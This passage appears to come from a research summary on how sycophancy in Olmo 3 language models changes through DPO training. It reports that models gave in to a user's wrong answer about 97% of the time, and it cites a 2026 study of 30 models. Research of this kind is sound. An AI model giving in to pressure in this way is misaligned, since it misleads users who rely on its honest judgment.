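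The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure sycophancy. When the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after, so DPO had little room to increase the rate. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) used moral questions and inserted a prewritten verdict as the model's first answer. On their test, training slightly reduced how often the Olmo 3 chat model gave in but increased how often the reasoning model did. They followed 30 models through training and found that most already gave in to pressure before any preference training. For both Olmo 3 models, though, the DPO stage largely determined which questions the finished model would give in on.
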